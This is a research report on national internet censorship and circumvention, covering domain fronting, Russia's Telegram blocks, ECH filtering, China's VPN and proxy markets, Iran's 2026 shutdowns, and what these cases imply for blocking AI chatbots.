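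These figures went out of date quickly. In October 2023, Fastly told the Tor Project by email that it would forbid fronting from 27 February 2024, to stop malicious outsiders from using its customers' names. The email, reproduced in full in Bocovich's *Fastly to block domain fronting in February 2024* (2023), exempted existing uses until their certificates expired. Microsoft had blocked fronting on new cloud resources since November 2022, according to its *General availability* (2023). In *Delaying Domain Front Block on Azure Front Door and CDN services* (2023), it postponed the change for existing customers until January 2024, citing their "interest and feedback".

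Fronting lasts only as long as the company that runs the servers tolerates it. It works best through the largest companies, but these also have the most customers who object to strangers using their domain names. Some smaller networks may still permit fronting, though they give less protection because a censor loses less by blocking them.

### Russia's attempt to block Telegram

Russia's government accepted collateral damage to other services when it tried to block the messaging app Telegram. In July 2017, Russia's security service, the FSB, demanded the keys to users' messages. Telegram refused, and on 16 April 2018 the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered internet providers to block the app.

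Telegram kept moving its service to new addresses in Google's and Amazon's clouds. *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021), based on interviews with 23 Russian technical experts, internet providers, journalists and activists, identifies this as Telegram's main defence. Unlike fronting, which disguises the name, this technique changes the address, but it also depended on the cloud companies, which had to let Telegram keep changing addresses without limit.

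Roskomnadzor responded by blocking whole ranges of cloud addresses. One widely reported count was 15.8 million addresses, while Tom's Hardware's *Amazon To Stop Signal From Using Domain Fronting On Its Infrastructure* reported more than 18 million. The number changed daily, so both may be right for different dates. The blocks disrupted banks, retail chains and many websites with no connection to Telegram.

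Telegram itself was barely affected. It went down but was back within hours, according to The Star's *Russia lifts ineffective ban on Telegram messaging app* (2020). Ermoshina and Musiani found that some people could use it without any circumvention tool because small and medium-sized providers did not always carry out the order. Government ministries kept running their own Telegram channels.

Roskomnadzor later shortened its blocklist, but about 650,000 addresses were still blocked when it lifted the ban on 18 June 2020, according to Pigman's *In memoriam* (2020), and the number fell to just over 30,000 soon afterwards. During the two-year ban, Telegram's Russian users doubled from around 15 million to 30 million. Ermoshina and Musiani conclude that the ban did not affect this growth. The figures don't quite establish this, since nobody knows how fast Telegram would have grown without a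 ban, but the block clearly failed to keep most people away.

Russia tried to block Telegram despite the collateral damage, which seems to have mattered more once the block had failed. Roskomnadzor had disrupted banks and shops but caused only sporadic Telegram outages. By 2020, members of parliament were arguing that the ban was damaging the government's prestige, because it was unenforceable and the state itself used the app for coronavirus announcements.

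Russia has since blocked Telegram more successfully. The app stopped working without a VPN at the start of April 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *By Blocking Telegram, the Kremlin Is Shooting Itself in the Foot* (2026), an opinion column that describes anger even among the Kremlin's long-standing supporters. Better equipment probably helped. In 2018, providers worked mainly from lists of addresses. Russia has since installed inspection devices in their networks, known by the Russian initials TSPU, that can single out particular kinds of traffic. The government may also have become more willing to tolerate disruption, as some other states have.

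### How states treat Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides a site's real name behind that of its hosting company, which creates much the same dilemma for a censor as domain fronting. Unlike domain fronting, ECH has the hosting company's consent. Cloudflare, for example, supplies the visible name itself and accepts the hidden one, so no outsider uses a customer's domain as cover.

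States easily blocked ESNI, the forerunner of ECH. It encrypted only the server name, and few browsers used it by default, so connections that used it stood out. China began resetting all ESNI connections in July 2020. *Measuring the Accessibility of Domain Name Encryption* (2022) also found ESNI filtering in Iran and in three of the Russian networks it tested, where each provider ran its own blocks.

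China and Iran have not extended this direct blocking to ECH. Niere and colleagues suspect that both want to avoid the collateral damage of blocking connections that carry only browsers' dummy ECH fields. If so, browser makers have made ECH too disruptive to block, which they did not manage with ESNI. Both countries do block encrypted name lookups, which causes much less collateral damage. In a 2024 study that Niere and colleagues cite, censors blocked 36% of encrypted lookups sent from China, compared with 6% worldwide.

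Russia's direct block on ECH applies only to connections that carry Cloudflare's outer name and go to Cloudflare's published address ranges. Niere and colleagues confirmed the address condition by sending test messages to 1,500 more servers. The block does not affect the dummy fields that browsers send to other sites, so Russia avoids most of the damage those fields were meant to cause.

Russia's filter stopped thousands of the country's websites from loading, according to The Record's *Russia's internet watchdog blocks thousands of websites that use Cloudflare's privacy service*. Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator, advised the sites' owners to leave Cloudflare. heise online's *Blockade by censorship authority* explains that the regulator regards Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which hides the name of the site a user visits, as a threat because it prevents the blocking of individual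 sites.

The damage was easier for Russia to bear than in 2018. A bank that lost its cloud servers in the Telegram block could do little except wait or move, whereas the owner of a site that uses ECH can often restore access by turning ECH off. Niere and colleagues found that the number of popular sites advertising ECH fell from almost 180,000 in November 2024 to around 150,000 by April 2025. They suggest owners disabled it or left Cloudflare, but they don't link the fall to Russia.

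Hajda and colleagues point out that Cloudflare dominates ECH so completely that a filter for one visible name can block almost all ECH use. This concentration helps the censor, even though large shared hosts are supposed to protect ECH by letting one visible name stand for more than a million sites. If other large hosts adopted ECH under their own names, a censor would need more rules and would risk disrupting more sites.

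### AI inside clouds and everyday software

AI models can run on servers that are disruptive to block, even if AI companies don't disguise their traffic. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell them through their clouds, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Search engines, office suites and programming tools also have models built in. A firm that blocks the ChatGPT and Claude websites leaves all of these routes open.

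Blocking an entire cloud would close many of them, but it would also disrupt a great many other services. Chen and colleagues measured this damage indirectly when they studied how a censor might block Snowflake's volunteers. Home internet providers accounted for more than 80% of the volunteers but less than 10% of the damage to popular websites. Hosting companies accounted for under 15% of the volunteers and more than 80% of the damage. The damage rose abruptly once the blocklist included major clouds such as Amazon's. Most commercial AI runs on such clouds.

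An operator can often block a single cloud service without blocking the whole cloud. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, has its own server names, so a filter can block it without affecting a company's files or websites on the same cloud. But the filter would cut off every application that uses Bedrock over that network, because the server name doesn't show which model or account a request uses.

Embedded AI is harder to isolate because the user's device may never contact the model. Suppose a firm uses a customer-support program that runs in Amazon's cloud. An employee pastes in a complaint, and the program's server sends it to a language model and returns a draft reply. The office network carries only the connection to the support program. Even with TLS inspection, the firm would see the complaint going to an approved supplier, but not that the supplier had passed it to a model. To stop this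 at the network, the firm would have to block the support program.

Domain fronting also made traffic hard to block without blocking other services, but cloud companies earned little from it, and it annoyed customers and governments. Cloud companies earn money every time a customer uses an AI model, so they have no comparable reason to stop running models on the same servers as other services. They can still refuse particular users or countries.

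### What an account setting can switch off

An organisation that pays for the software can ask the supplier to switch off the AI feature and leave everything else running, which is a better option than blocking the network. The examples below show how the two kinds of control differ.

| AI service | What a network block would stop | What the organisation's administrator can set |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Amazon Bedrock | Every application that reaches the service over that network, whichever model it uses | Deny the whole service, or chosen models, to all the organisation's cloud accounts |
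| Microsoft 365 Copilot, in Word, Excel and Outlook | Potentially other parts of the office suite, because they share many server names | Assign or withhold licences; allow or refuse Anthropic's models within Copilot |
| Gemini in Gmail and Google Docs | Gmail and Docs themselves | Turn Gemini on or off for everyone or for chosen groups |
| GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant | Only the assistant, because it has its own server names | Assign seats and choose which models programmers may use |

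The supplier enforces these account settings on its own servers, so they work whatever network the employee is on. If a company turns off Gemini for its staff, someone who signs in to a work account from home or through a tunnel still won't have it. In this one respect, an account setting holds up against a determined user better than any network block.

An employer's settings cover only the organisation's own accounts, so an employee can avoid them by opening a private browser window and signing in to a personal Google account. Google and Microsoft let a company's gateway limit sign-in to the company's accounts by adding a label to each request, but this requires TLS inspection. Account controls also miss public search, because people can get AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results without signing in.

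GitHub uses different server names for individual and business subscriptions to its assistant, so a company can block the personal version and keep the one it pays for without decrypting any traffic. This works only because GitHub chose to use separate names. If a supplier uses the same names for both versions, server-name filtering can't tell them apart.

A government does not administer the software its citizens buy, so it cannot turn off an AI feature itself. It can order the supplier to turn the feature off in its territory, and a supplier with local staff and customers has a strong reason to comply. If the supplier refuses, the government must either block the whole product or allow the feature, a similar choice to the one Russia faced in 2018. The harm from blocking depends on how much the country relies on the product. China has blocked Google's services since 2014, so it loses little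 more by blocking the AI that Google has since built into them. A country whose ministries and companies use Google's email and document software would have to replace it first.

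## How many people get round national internet blocks, and who are they?

Whether someone tries to get round a national block depends on how much they want the blocked service, how hard it is to reach and how likely they think punishment is. Most of the evidence comes from China, which has blocked many of the world's most popular websites for years but has never closed off every tunnel.

### Censorship as a tax

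The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that a block that people can get round suits the Chinese government better than a perfect one would. She divides censorship into fear, which is the threat of punishment; friction, which makes information slower, more expensive or more annoying to reach; and flooding, which buries it under distracting material. The Great Firewall, China's system for filtering traffic with the outside world, works mainly through friction. Roberts compares it to a tax, because people who badly want a foreign website spend money and effort to reach it, and everyone else does without.

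Censors who rely on fear have to make their rules known, which can backfire. In one of Roberts's experiments, people who saw a page announcing a block were more likely to keep looking for material on the same topic, and less likely to say afterwards that they supported internet regulation. A failed connection provokes people less, because many put it down to a technical fault. China therefore directs most of its threats at people with large audiences, such as journalists and activists, and relies on friction for everyone else.

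Roberts also analysed a 2015 survey of people living in Chinese cities. Of the respondents, 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of these knew that the Great Firewall existed and that there were ways round it. Only 5% of all respondents had ever got round it, which is about 8% of the internet users and about 16% of those who knew it was possible. Ignorance therefore explains part of the block's success, but most people who knew about circumvention had never done it.

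In her 2017 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts described the reasons people gave for not getting round the Great Firewall. Many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear. The people who did get round it were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than the rest, and were more likely to have travelled abroad or to work for a foreign company. Roberts calls the firewall a regressive tax because it falls hardest on people with the least time, money and knowledge.

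### When is circumvention worth the trouble?

Roberts's account can be written as a simple decision rule. A person circumvents a block when

B > C + p × S

where B is the benefit of reaching the blocked service, C is the cost in money and effort, p is the chance of punishment and S is how bad the punishment would be. All four are the person's own estimates, which may be badly wrong. The figures below are made up and cover one month.

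| Person | B | C | p | S | C + p × S | Circumvents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual reader of foreign news | $2 | $8 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $13 | No |
| Programmer who wants a foreign chatbot | $50 | $8 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $13 | Yes |
| The same programmer on a closely monitored network | $50 | $8 | 1% | $5,000 | $58 | No |

The government doesn't need to threaten the casual reader, because the site is worth less to her than the $8 cost. Doubling that cost would make no difference to the programmer. To stop him, the government would have to make punishment more likely or more severe, or make the tunnel too unreliable to be much use.

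### Free access for students in Beijing

An experiment with university students in Beijing removed nearly all the expense and effort of getting round the blocks. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 undergraduates in November 2015. They set aside 331 who already used circumvention tools and randomly gave about two thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to one. The subscription normally cost $25 a month. The tool took less than a minute to set up and then ran without further effort.

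Among students who received only the subscription, 55% activated it. Of those, 27% hardly used it afterwards, so about 40% of the group became active users. Chen and Yang also gave a random group free accounts on a Chinese video service, at the same time and by the same means, and 86% activated them within a week. This suggests that students who didn't activate the subscription were not just ignoring messages from the researchers.

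Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the tool visited foreign news sites regularly, although active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites. Google and its services took up the largest share of that time (22%), followed by YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read the news. For two months, they sent newsletters describing what foreign news sites offered, but these had little effect. They then ran four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Students with free access started reading the site, and many kept reading after the payments stopped. When the subscription ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it, and 52% renewed it or said they would buy another tool. Nearly 21% of the students given access without encouragement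 also planned to keep it, presumably for search, social media and entertainment.

Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how useful uncensored news would be to them. They doubt that fear was a major reason for the low interest, since payments of $2.50 were enough to overcome it. Their argument is persuasive for these students at that time, but the students may have thought a tool supplied by a university research project was safer than one they had found themselves.

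Circumvention also varied widely between the students' two universities, which are in the same city. Before the experiment, 22% of participants from the more prestigious university used a circumvention tool, compared with 3.4% at the other. Existing users came from richer and better-connected families. A national average can therefore be a poor guide to the people a particular block is meant to stop.

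### How many people do it in China?

The Chinese government publishes no figures on circumvention. Outside estimates range from 3% to 30% of internet users, according to GPPi (2026), a think tank in Berlin. Of the 721 million internet users that Chen and Yang give for 2016, that would be 22 million to 216 million people.

*Evading the Locknet*, by Batke and Edelson, cites both the highest estimates, about 30% for 2015 and 2018, and the lowest, about 3% for 2022. The government began a crackdown on unapproved VPNs in 2017, but the estimates are too different in kind to show that it removed nine users in ten.

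The high estimates count people who have ever used a VPN. The 2015 figure seems to come from a survey by the market research company GWI. According to the World Economic Forum's *How well does China embrace the internet?* (2015), that survey found that 32% of Chinese internet users, or 148 million people, had used a VPN. GWI surveys internet users aged 16 to 64, and some of those who had used a VPN might only have connected to an office network. In the same year, the survey that Roberts analysed found that about 8% of urban internet users had ever got round the Great Firewall. The two results differ by a factor of four, so differences in method could also explain much of the apparent fall between 2018 and 2022.

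Low estimates, by contrast, miss some users. Some researchers count downloads from app stores, but China keeps unapproved VPNs out of the stores that most people there use. TechRadar's *China ranks last in VPN adoption globally* explains that one such count covered only global providers and sorted users by the country of their app store account. That count therefore missed small providers, direct downloads and anyone in China with a foreign account.

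Other evidence suggests that circumvention became harder. Batke and Edelson report that one international tool had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later. Some of the users it lost probably moved to other services, so this drop overstates the overall fall in circumvention.

ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China's VPN Crackdown* (2026) also concludes that the campaign has worked. Leaked files from Geedge Networks, the Chinese filtering company, include traffic records from Xinjiang in 2023. According to Mysterium VPN, a VPN seller, researchers who studied these files put VPN use there at between 0.4% and a few per cent of the population. Measured traffic is better evidence than a survey, but Xinjiang is an extreme case. Batke and Edelson say Uyghurs there can face detention just for having a circumvention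 app on their phones.

The true national figure is probably well below 30%. Assuming the 2022 estimate was right, Batke and Edelson calculate that the total would be well under 10% even if the number of users doubled in 2023, as one news report said. They suspect that users are concentrated in richer cities, where foreign visitors would meet them and think circumvention is common.

Batke and Edelson think domestic alternatives explain part of the low use. One user told researchers that they had persuaded their parents to join a family chat on the encrypted app Signal, but it didn't last because everyone else the family knew was on the Chinese app WeChat. A provider of circumvention tools said that many people in China almost never come across a blocked website by accident. People who do use VPNs often have non-political reasons. In a 2018 industry analysis, 54% said they wanted better entertainment.

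### The Instagram block

Friction deters people less when it interrupts a habit. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which was popular on the mainland and had no close Chinese equivalent. To study the response, Roberts and her co-author William Hobbs collected more than 400,000 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China.

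The average number of people posting each day in Hobbs and Roberts's sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376 after the block. The 53% who stayed had to use a circumvention tool if they were posting from the mainland. Users who had received more likes and comments before the block were more likely to stay. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got round the block, but this depends on guesses about how many users tag their location.

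Many of these people seem to have been new to circumvention. The number of VPNs among the ten most downloaded free productivity apps for iPhones in China rose from zero the day before the block to four the day after that.

The new tools also opened every other site the Great Firewall blocked. The number of new Twitter accounts in the researchers' sample rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. The newcomers mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but some also followed foreign news outlets. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, rose by about 160,000 in a day. The page counts covered readers worldwide, so some of the rise may have come from outside China. Twitter use did not jump in the same way in Hong Kong, though, which suggests that the Instagram block, rather than interest in the protests, caused the jump in mainland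 China.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Each popular service that a government blocks gives people another reason to get a tool that also opens all the others. This follows from the decision rule once B includes everything the tool unlocks. In the made-up table, the casual reader would not pay $13 to reach a news site worth $2 to her. If the government then blocks a photo app that she values at $15, the tool becomes worth $17 to her. She gets it for the photos and can then read the news site at no extra cost.

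The Instagram case is consistent with the friction account, because the block still halved the use of Instagram. But it shows that friction can reduce the use of one service while increasing the use of others that worry the government more. Hobbs and Roberts expect this when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and punishment is unlikely. They note that China slowed down Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have weaned people off it. In the months after the Instagram block, China made VPNs harder to use, though nobody outside the government knows whether the two were connected.

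### A market in cheap proxies

China's crackdown on well-known VPNs has helped create a large underground market, where small operators sell subscriptions to tunnel servers (proxies). Customers call these services "airports". In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who get round the Great Firewall, searched for sales websites and tested a sample of the services.

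The survey ran from October 2024 to January 2025 and collected 1,667 complete responses. Commercial proxies were the most popular ready-made tool, used by 55% of respondents. The share who ran their own server was also 55%, and respondents could choose more than one answer. Neither figure can be applied to the Chinese population as a whole, because the researchers recruited through groups devoted to circumvention. Nearly half of respondents arrived through a link first posted on a specialist forum. Habib and colleagues accept that their respondents are probably more technical and more motivated than most people who circumvent the blocks, which must partly explain why so many ran their own servers.

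The services are cheap. Respondents who used only these services paid a median of $2.80 a month, while those who relied on their own servers paid $4.60. Habib and colleagues found 3,431 working sales websites and regard that count as a minimum. But one operator may run several sites, and people in the field told the researchers there were probably several hundred operators.

Batke and Edelson report that, according to local governments that have prosecuted sellers, a single service can have thousands or even tens of thousands of customers. If 500 operators had 10,000 customers each, they would serve 5 million people. With 50,000 customers each, they would serve 25 million, or about 3.5% of the 2016 internet population. These are only rough assumptions, but they show that thousands of sales websites could exist even if only a small share of internet users got round the blocks.

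People who pay for a proxy service often get a faster connection to foreign servers than people who connect directly. Habib and colleagues downloaded a file every hour for a week through 35 services. The median speed was 132 megabits per second through the proxies and 64 over a direct connection, and the proxies were faster in 72% of measurements. The gap was largest at the busiest time of day, when the proxies slowed to about 72 megabits per second and the direct connection to about 7.

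The route probably explains this. A customer usually connects to a server inside China, and the operator carries the traffic to a second server abroad. Operators say they use leased private lines that avoid the crowded public gateways at the border, though the researchers could not confirm this. They also tested only the more responsive servers, and in 15% of the measurements the connection was almost uselessly slow. Still, for the price of a cup of coffee, many people can apparently avoid the slow foreign connections that are part of the friction the Great Firewall creates.

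In August 2025, the researchers tested which foreign websites could be reached through the 15 services still running. Thirteen could reach ChatGPT, 13 Anthropic's Claude and ten Google's Gemini. Some operators advertise access to ChatGPT and charge more for servers that provide it. The test checked only whether each AI service appeared to be available, not whether it would accept a customer's account.

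The researchers tried eight better-known circumvention tools, and five did not work in China at all. The small operators do better as a group because there are so many of them. The authorities regularly shut individual services down, and some operators disappear with their customers' money, so several respondents said they paid for more than one subscription. But 95% of the sales websites run on two free software packages, so new services are easy to start and can replace those that close.

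Many operators also censor what their customers can see. Habib and colleagues tried 368 sensitive websites through the same 15 services, and only two services allowed access to all of them. Twelve services blocked sites connected to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and nine blocked foreign news outlets. Some operators may share the government's views, while others may hope to attract less attention from the police. Customers can still buy access to ChatGPT, and they seem to tolerate the political censorship, probably because many of them mainly want entertainment and AI tools.

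### The risk of punishment

Roberts's friction account assumes that ordinary users have little to fear, and for most of the past decade that was broadly true. Batke and Edelson write that the vast majority of people who get round the blocks never suffer serious harm. Fines of a million renminbi and prison sentences are extremely rare, but they are also arbitrary, so people struggle to judge their own risk. Customers of the commercial proxies usually pay through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which are tied to their real identities. In the survey by Habib and colleagues, 47 people volunteered that they feared the authorities would catch them or their supplier.

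The risk appears to be rising in some workplaces. Since September 2026, universities, hospitals and government departments in several parts of China have issued legal warnings about circumvention and bought equipment that links network activity to named users, according to China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026). The site's weekly digest, *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026), describes tender documents for systems that would identify and profile each person, inspect encrypted traffic, keep evidence and support disciplinary action. According to the digest, the emphasis is moving from blocking people to investigating and catching them.

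A tender document describes what a buyer wants, which the equipment may not be able to do, and real tunnels are hard to detect without many false alarms. But the system could change people's behaviour even if it missed most tunnels. In the made-up table, the programmer gave up when his chance of punishment rose from 0.1% to 1%. A hospital that caught a few staff and publicised their punishment could make everyone else think the risk was at least 1%.

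### Piracy and age checks in democracies

Democracies also block websites, usually without penalising people who get round the block. Two cases are useful because users could reach substitutes more easily than a tunnel.

British courts ordered internet providers to block the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay in 2012 and larger groups of piracy sites in 2013 and 2014. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues compared how people's browsing changed after each round. When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users mostly moved to other piracy sites, some turned to VPNs, and the use of legal services did not increase. The larger rounds reduced piracy and increased the use of paid streaming. Finding another piracy site takes little effort when only one is blocked, but it gets harder as more are blocked, until a legal subscription seems easier.

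Laws in many US states require pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and some large sites have responded by blocking all visitors from those states. David Lang and colleagues studied the effects using Google search data. Searches for the largest site that complied fell sharply, while searches for VPNs and for a major site that did not comply rose. Searches are a rough guide to visits, and the data don't distinguish children from adults who didn't want to show identification. Even so, the laws moved some people to a site that did not comply, which was the opposite of what supporters wanted.

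In both cases, a tunnel was only one of several ways to respond, and often not the easiest. A ban on a single chatbot may likewise lead to little circumvention, because its users can switch to another. A ban on every good chatbot would give people a stronger reason to get a tunnel, particularly if they already relied on chatbots for work.

### Which findings apply to AI?

The low demand for foreign news is probably a poor guide to the demand for AI. The students in Beijing ignored the *New York Times*, but those who used the tool spent more than an hour a day on foreign websites, with Google at the top of the list. A chatbot is more like a search engine than a newspaper, since its value is obvious from the first few uses and people return to it to get things done. The commercial proxy market supports this comparison, since operators can charge extra for access to ChatGPT.

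Domestic substitutes should matter as much for AI as they have for social media, though in a different way. People in China stay on WeChat because their friends and relatives use it. They have no such reason to stay with a chatbot, so their choice depends on whether the permitted one is good enough for the task. A student who wants help with a letter may not notice the difference between a Chinese model and an American one, while a programmer may notice it every day. A block could therefore keep most people on domestic models but fail to stop those who gain the most from foreign ones.

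The timing of a block is likely to matter too. People who have never used a foreign chatbot have no habit of relying on it, so blocking it early should cause little circumvention. Blocking one that millions of people already use at work looks more like the Instagram case, in which the most active users were also the most likely to stay. People who got round the block would also gain access to everything else the government blocks.

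Many people who want foreign AI already have a way to reach it. Someone who subscribes to a proxy to watch films can open a chatbot through it with no extra effort. For people who don't have a proxy, the price is a minor obstacle. A $2.80 monthly subscription pays for itself if the chatbot saves 17 minutes a month for someone whose time is worth $10 an hour. Finding a service, setting it up and replacing it when it fails are probably bigger obstacles, but most of that work is only occasional.

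But daily use makes punishment more likely. If each day of use carries a 0.1% chance of being caught, someone who uses a chatbot once a week for 50 weeks has about a 5% chance of being caught (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and someone who uses it on 250 working days has about a 22% chance. The benefit also grows with each day of use, while the money and effort needed to get and maintain the tunnel stay about the same. Friction therefore deters daily users much less than occasional ones, but the threat of punishment can deter both.

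## Do approved-destination lists and shutdowns close the gaps, and at what cost?

A blocklist always lags behind determined users, because they can tunnel through any foreign server that isn't on it yet, and renting a new one takes little time or money. An allowlist names the approved destinations and blocks everything else. A newly rented server is unreachable until someone approves it, so users can't tunnel through it.

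An operator using an allowlist also avoids the error-prone work of recognising tunnels. The filter drops any connection to an unapproved address, whether it carries a tunnel, a card payment or a software update. Every harmless site missing from the list therefore stops working too.

The routes that remain either avoid the operator's network or pass through something the operator has approved. A satellite terminal or a foreign SIM card can connect through a company the operator doesn't control. An approved service can carry traffic the operator didn't intend to allow, for example when an office program passes text to a language model. People with fuller access can also share or sell it.

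A longer list is therefore much more likely to contain a gap. Suppose each approved destination independently has a 1% chance of offering a way out. The chance that none of k destinations does is then 0.99ᵏ, which is 95% for five destinations, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. The 1% is invented, but at any similar figure the chance of a gap-free list falls quickly as the list grows.

### Iran's central gateway

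Nearly all internet traffic between Iran and the outside world passes through a gateway run by one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. A separate domestic network can keep government services and Iranian sites working when the company closes that gateway.

During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran used a fairly loose allowlist, which approved types of traffic rather than destinations. Aryapour (2025), in *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout*, says the network forwarded only name lookups and ordinary web traffic. International traffic fell by about 90%, according to Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, but millions of Iranians kept partial access to the global internet, probably in part because a tunnel disguised as ordinary secure web traffic can pass such a list.

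Iran's shutdown in January 2026, during mass protests, was much harder to circumvent. Almost no traffic crossed the gateway for about ten days, and Aceto and colleagues conclude that no circumvention tool could work over an ordinary Iranian connection.

Networks announce to the rest of the internet which addresses they serve. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that Iran withdrew many of these announcements in 2019, but in 2026 left most of them in place and discarded the traffic at the gateway. Iran therefore still appeared to be online to anyone who monitored only the announcements. The number of machines that responded to probes from abroad fell by between 94% and 99% at the state telecom company, commercial providers and mobile networks, which suggests a single point of control. Russia's 2018 block on Telegram, by contrast,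 depended on the cooperation of each provider.

The table shows how far the 2026 controls reduced Iran's connections with the outside world. The counts of visible hosts (Iranian machines that appeared in daily scans from abroad) come from Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka. The February traffic figure comes from Aceto and colleagues, and the later ones come from *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), which uses Cloudflare's records.

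| Period in 2026 | What crossed the gateway | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8–25 January | Almost nothing | Visible hosts fell from about 935,000 to 19,000 |
| 26 January–27 February | Approved foreign services | Traffic at about 25% of its earlier level |
| 28 February–26 May | Almost nothing, except for approved users | Visible hosts fell to 10,000–11,000, about 1% of normal |
| From 27 May | More services, still with filtering | Traffic at 40% of its earlier level, later settling at about 59% |

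None of these figures is a share of people. They leave out the domestic network and anyone using a satellite link, and host counts can also overstate how many machines are online. After each shutdown, the count jumped to about 3.6 times its normal level, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of the extra machines did not exist. Equipment at the gateway was replying for empty addresses.

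The partial reopening in late January is the closest thing to a test of an allowlist for the general public. According to Aceto and colleagues, the approved services included Google, Gmail, GitHub and ChatGPT, while Instagram, Telegram and YouTube still required a circumvention tool. Users reported that more VPNs worked than in the first days of the shutdown. This suggests that the government struggled to make a list long enough for everyday use but restrictive enough to stop tunnels.

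ChatGPT's inclusion on the list also shows that an allowlist does not necessarily restrict AI use. The list controls only what passes through the gateway, and OpenAI could still refuse Iranian users itself.

### Access for approved people

In the second shutdown, which lasted 88 days, the Iranian government approved people as well as sites. Selected users already had "white SIM cards", which exempted them from the restrictions. In April the government launched Internet Pro, a paid service for businesses and other vetted groups. The Iran Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register, according to ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026).

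Filterwatch (2026), a project that monitors Iranian censorship, reports that the special SIM card cost over 2 million tomans, or about $13 at January's market rate, and that buyers had to formally verify their identity. Some business users also had to register a fixed address and sign a pledge not to misuse their access. These rules make it riskier to share a connection, because the authorities can trace it to a named customer. *The price of access* describes how informal markets in access still developed.

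Even approved users didn't have full internet access. DW reports a daily limit on foreign traffic, and many Internet Pro customers still needed a VPN for Instagram, X or YouTube. The two privileged tiers stayed in place after the general reopening in May, according to Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026).

For people without approval, satellite internet was the main remaining way to reach foreign services. Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that activists had helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into the country of roughly 90 million people since 2022. Owning one is illegal, and the dish is hard to hide. The government also jammed the signal, at times causing up to 80% of data packets to be lost in some areas while barely affecting others.

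Satellite internet worries Iranian officials because it bypasses the gateway. On 30 September, a deputy communications minister said that if satellite terminals became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*).

### Russia's targets and results

Russia has many more internet providers than Iran has gateways, so it filters traffic through inspection devices in the providers' own networks. These devices can't handle very high volumes of traffic, and some content passes unfiltered, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet* (2026). The system broke down temporarily on the night of 22 March 2026. Courts issued fines for 28 violations between October 2025 and March 2026, and a proposed law would fine providers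 4 million roubles ($53,500) for not fully complying with the filtering rules.

The regulator, Roskomnadzor, has also spent 2.27 billion roubles on a machine-learning traffic filter, as The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026) reports. Upgrading and installing the inspection devices will cost more than 10 billion roubles in 2026, according to Pskovskaya Lenta Novostey's *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ для блокировки интернет-трафика, потратив более 2 млрд рублей* (2026). Specialists told Forbes Russia that the new filter could look for tunnels by packet size, timing, session length and server type. Researchers have had some success with similar signals, but also many false alarms. The spending doesn't show that Roskomnadzor has done better.

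The most quoted figure, 95% effectiveness in blocking VPNs, is a target from a draft of Russia's national plan for AI up to 2030. Kommersant's *Власти собирались выявлять VPN-сервисы с помощью ИИ* (2026) reported in October 2026 that officials had proposed using AI to reach it. Govorit Moskva's *«Ъ»: в Минцифры предлагали добиться 95-процентной эффективности блокировки VPN* reported that, under the same draft, neural networks would analyse the features of VPN services that made up 70% of all blocked circumvention tools. The digital ministry replied that the current version of the plan contains neither figure. The filter has separate funding, according to Amir's *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs* (2026), so removing the target doesn't mean that the work has stopped.

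Two other targets for 2030 have circulated. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship* reports a target of 96% of civilian VPN traffic. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, quoted in InternetUA's *«Страх перед вільним інтернетом» за $700 мільйонів* (2026), reports a target of 92% of available VPN services and says the document disappeared from public view after people noticed it. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its account needs some caution. The targets also measure different things, because a regulator that blocked 92 of 100 VPN services would meet the 92% target even if most of their customers moved to the other eight.

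There is much less evidence of results. Domańska's *Rosja* (2026) describes the April 2026 block on Telegram as almost complete. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) reports that after the block, the app's owner, Pavel Durov, said nearly 65 million people in Russia still used it every day. Durov has an interest in a high number, and it doesn't show how many people left the app. But if it is even roughly right, tunnels were still very common that month.

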